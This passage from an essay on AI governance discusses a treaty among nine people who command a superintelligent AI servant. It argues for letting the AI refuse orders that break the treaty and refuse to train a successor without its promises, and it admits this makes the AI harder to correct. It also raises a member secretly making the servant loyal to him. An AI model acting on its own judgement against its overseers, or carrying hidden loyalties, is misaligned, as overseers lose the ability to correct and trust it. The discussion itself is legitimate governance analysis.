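The treaty's weak point is its amendment rule. If five votes, or even all nine, could change the treaty, the winner could expel the losers and then repeal their protection with the remaining votes. Each loser would have to keep a veto over changes to his own protection after losing his seat. The protection should also pass to his heirs, so that nobody would gain by killing him. The servant would have to refuse to train a successor that lacked the promise, because otherwise the winner could replace the servant with one that did not protect the losers.

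The members would still disagree about what the treaty meant. A winner might claim that a loser was plotting and that locking him up did not break the promise. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider letting the AI apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation or setting up a special court. A court would protect the loser better if he had helped choose its judges, but the winner would then have a reason to pack it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also points out that the proposal assumes an AI able to reflect on legal questions and refuse an illegal order. A superintelligence could presumably do both, but whether it would refuse depends on how its developers trained it.

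Letting a servant refuse some of its commander's orders makes it harder to correct, as does letting it judge what is legitimate. The problem should be smaller here, because a short list of protections for nine people leaves much less to the servant's judgement than a general duty to oppose tyranny. If the list contained a mistake, the members could correct it with the consent of whoever it protected.

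The nine would have to sign the treaty while each still thought he might lose. Suppose its protection leaves a member who loses the struggle for command 30 units better off and the winner 10 units worse off. A member with a one-in-nine chance of winning gains about 26 units on average by signing. The gain shrinks as his expected chance of winning rises, and above 75% he does better without the treaty. If a member refused to sign, the other eight would therefore have reason to think he expected to win. But a member who had already made the servant secretly loyal to him would sign at once, because the servant would never enforce the treaty against him.
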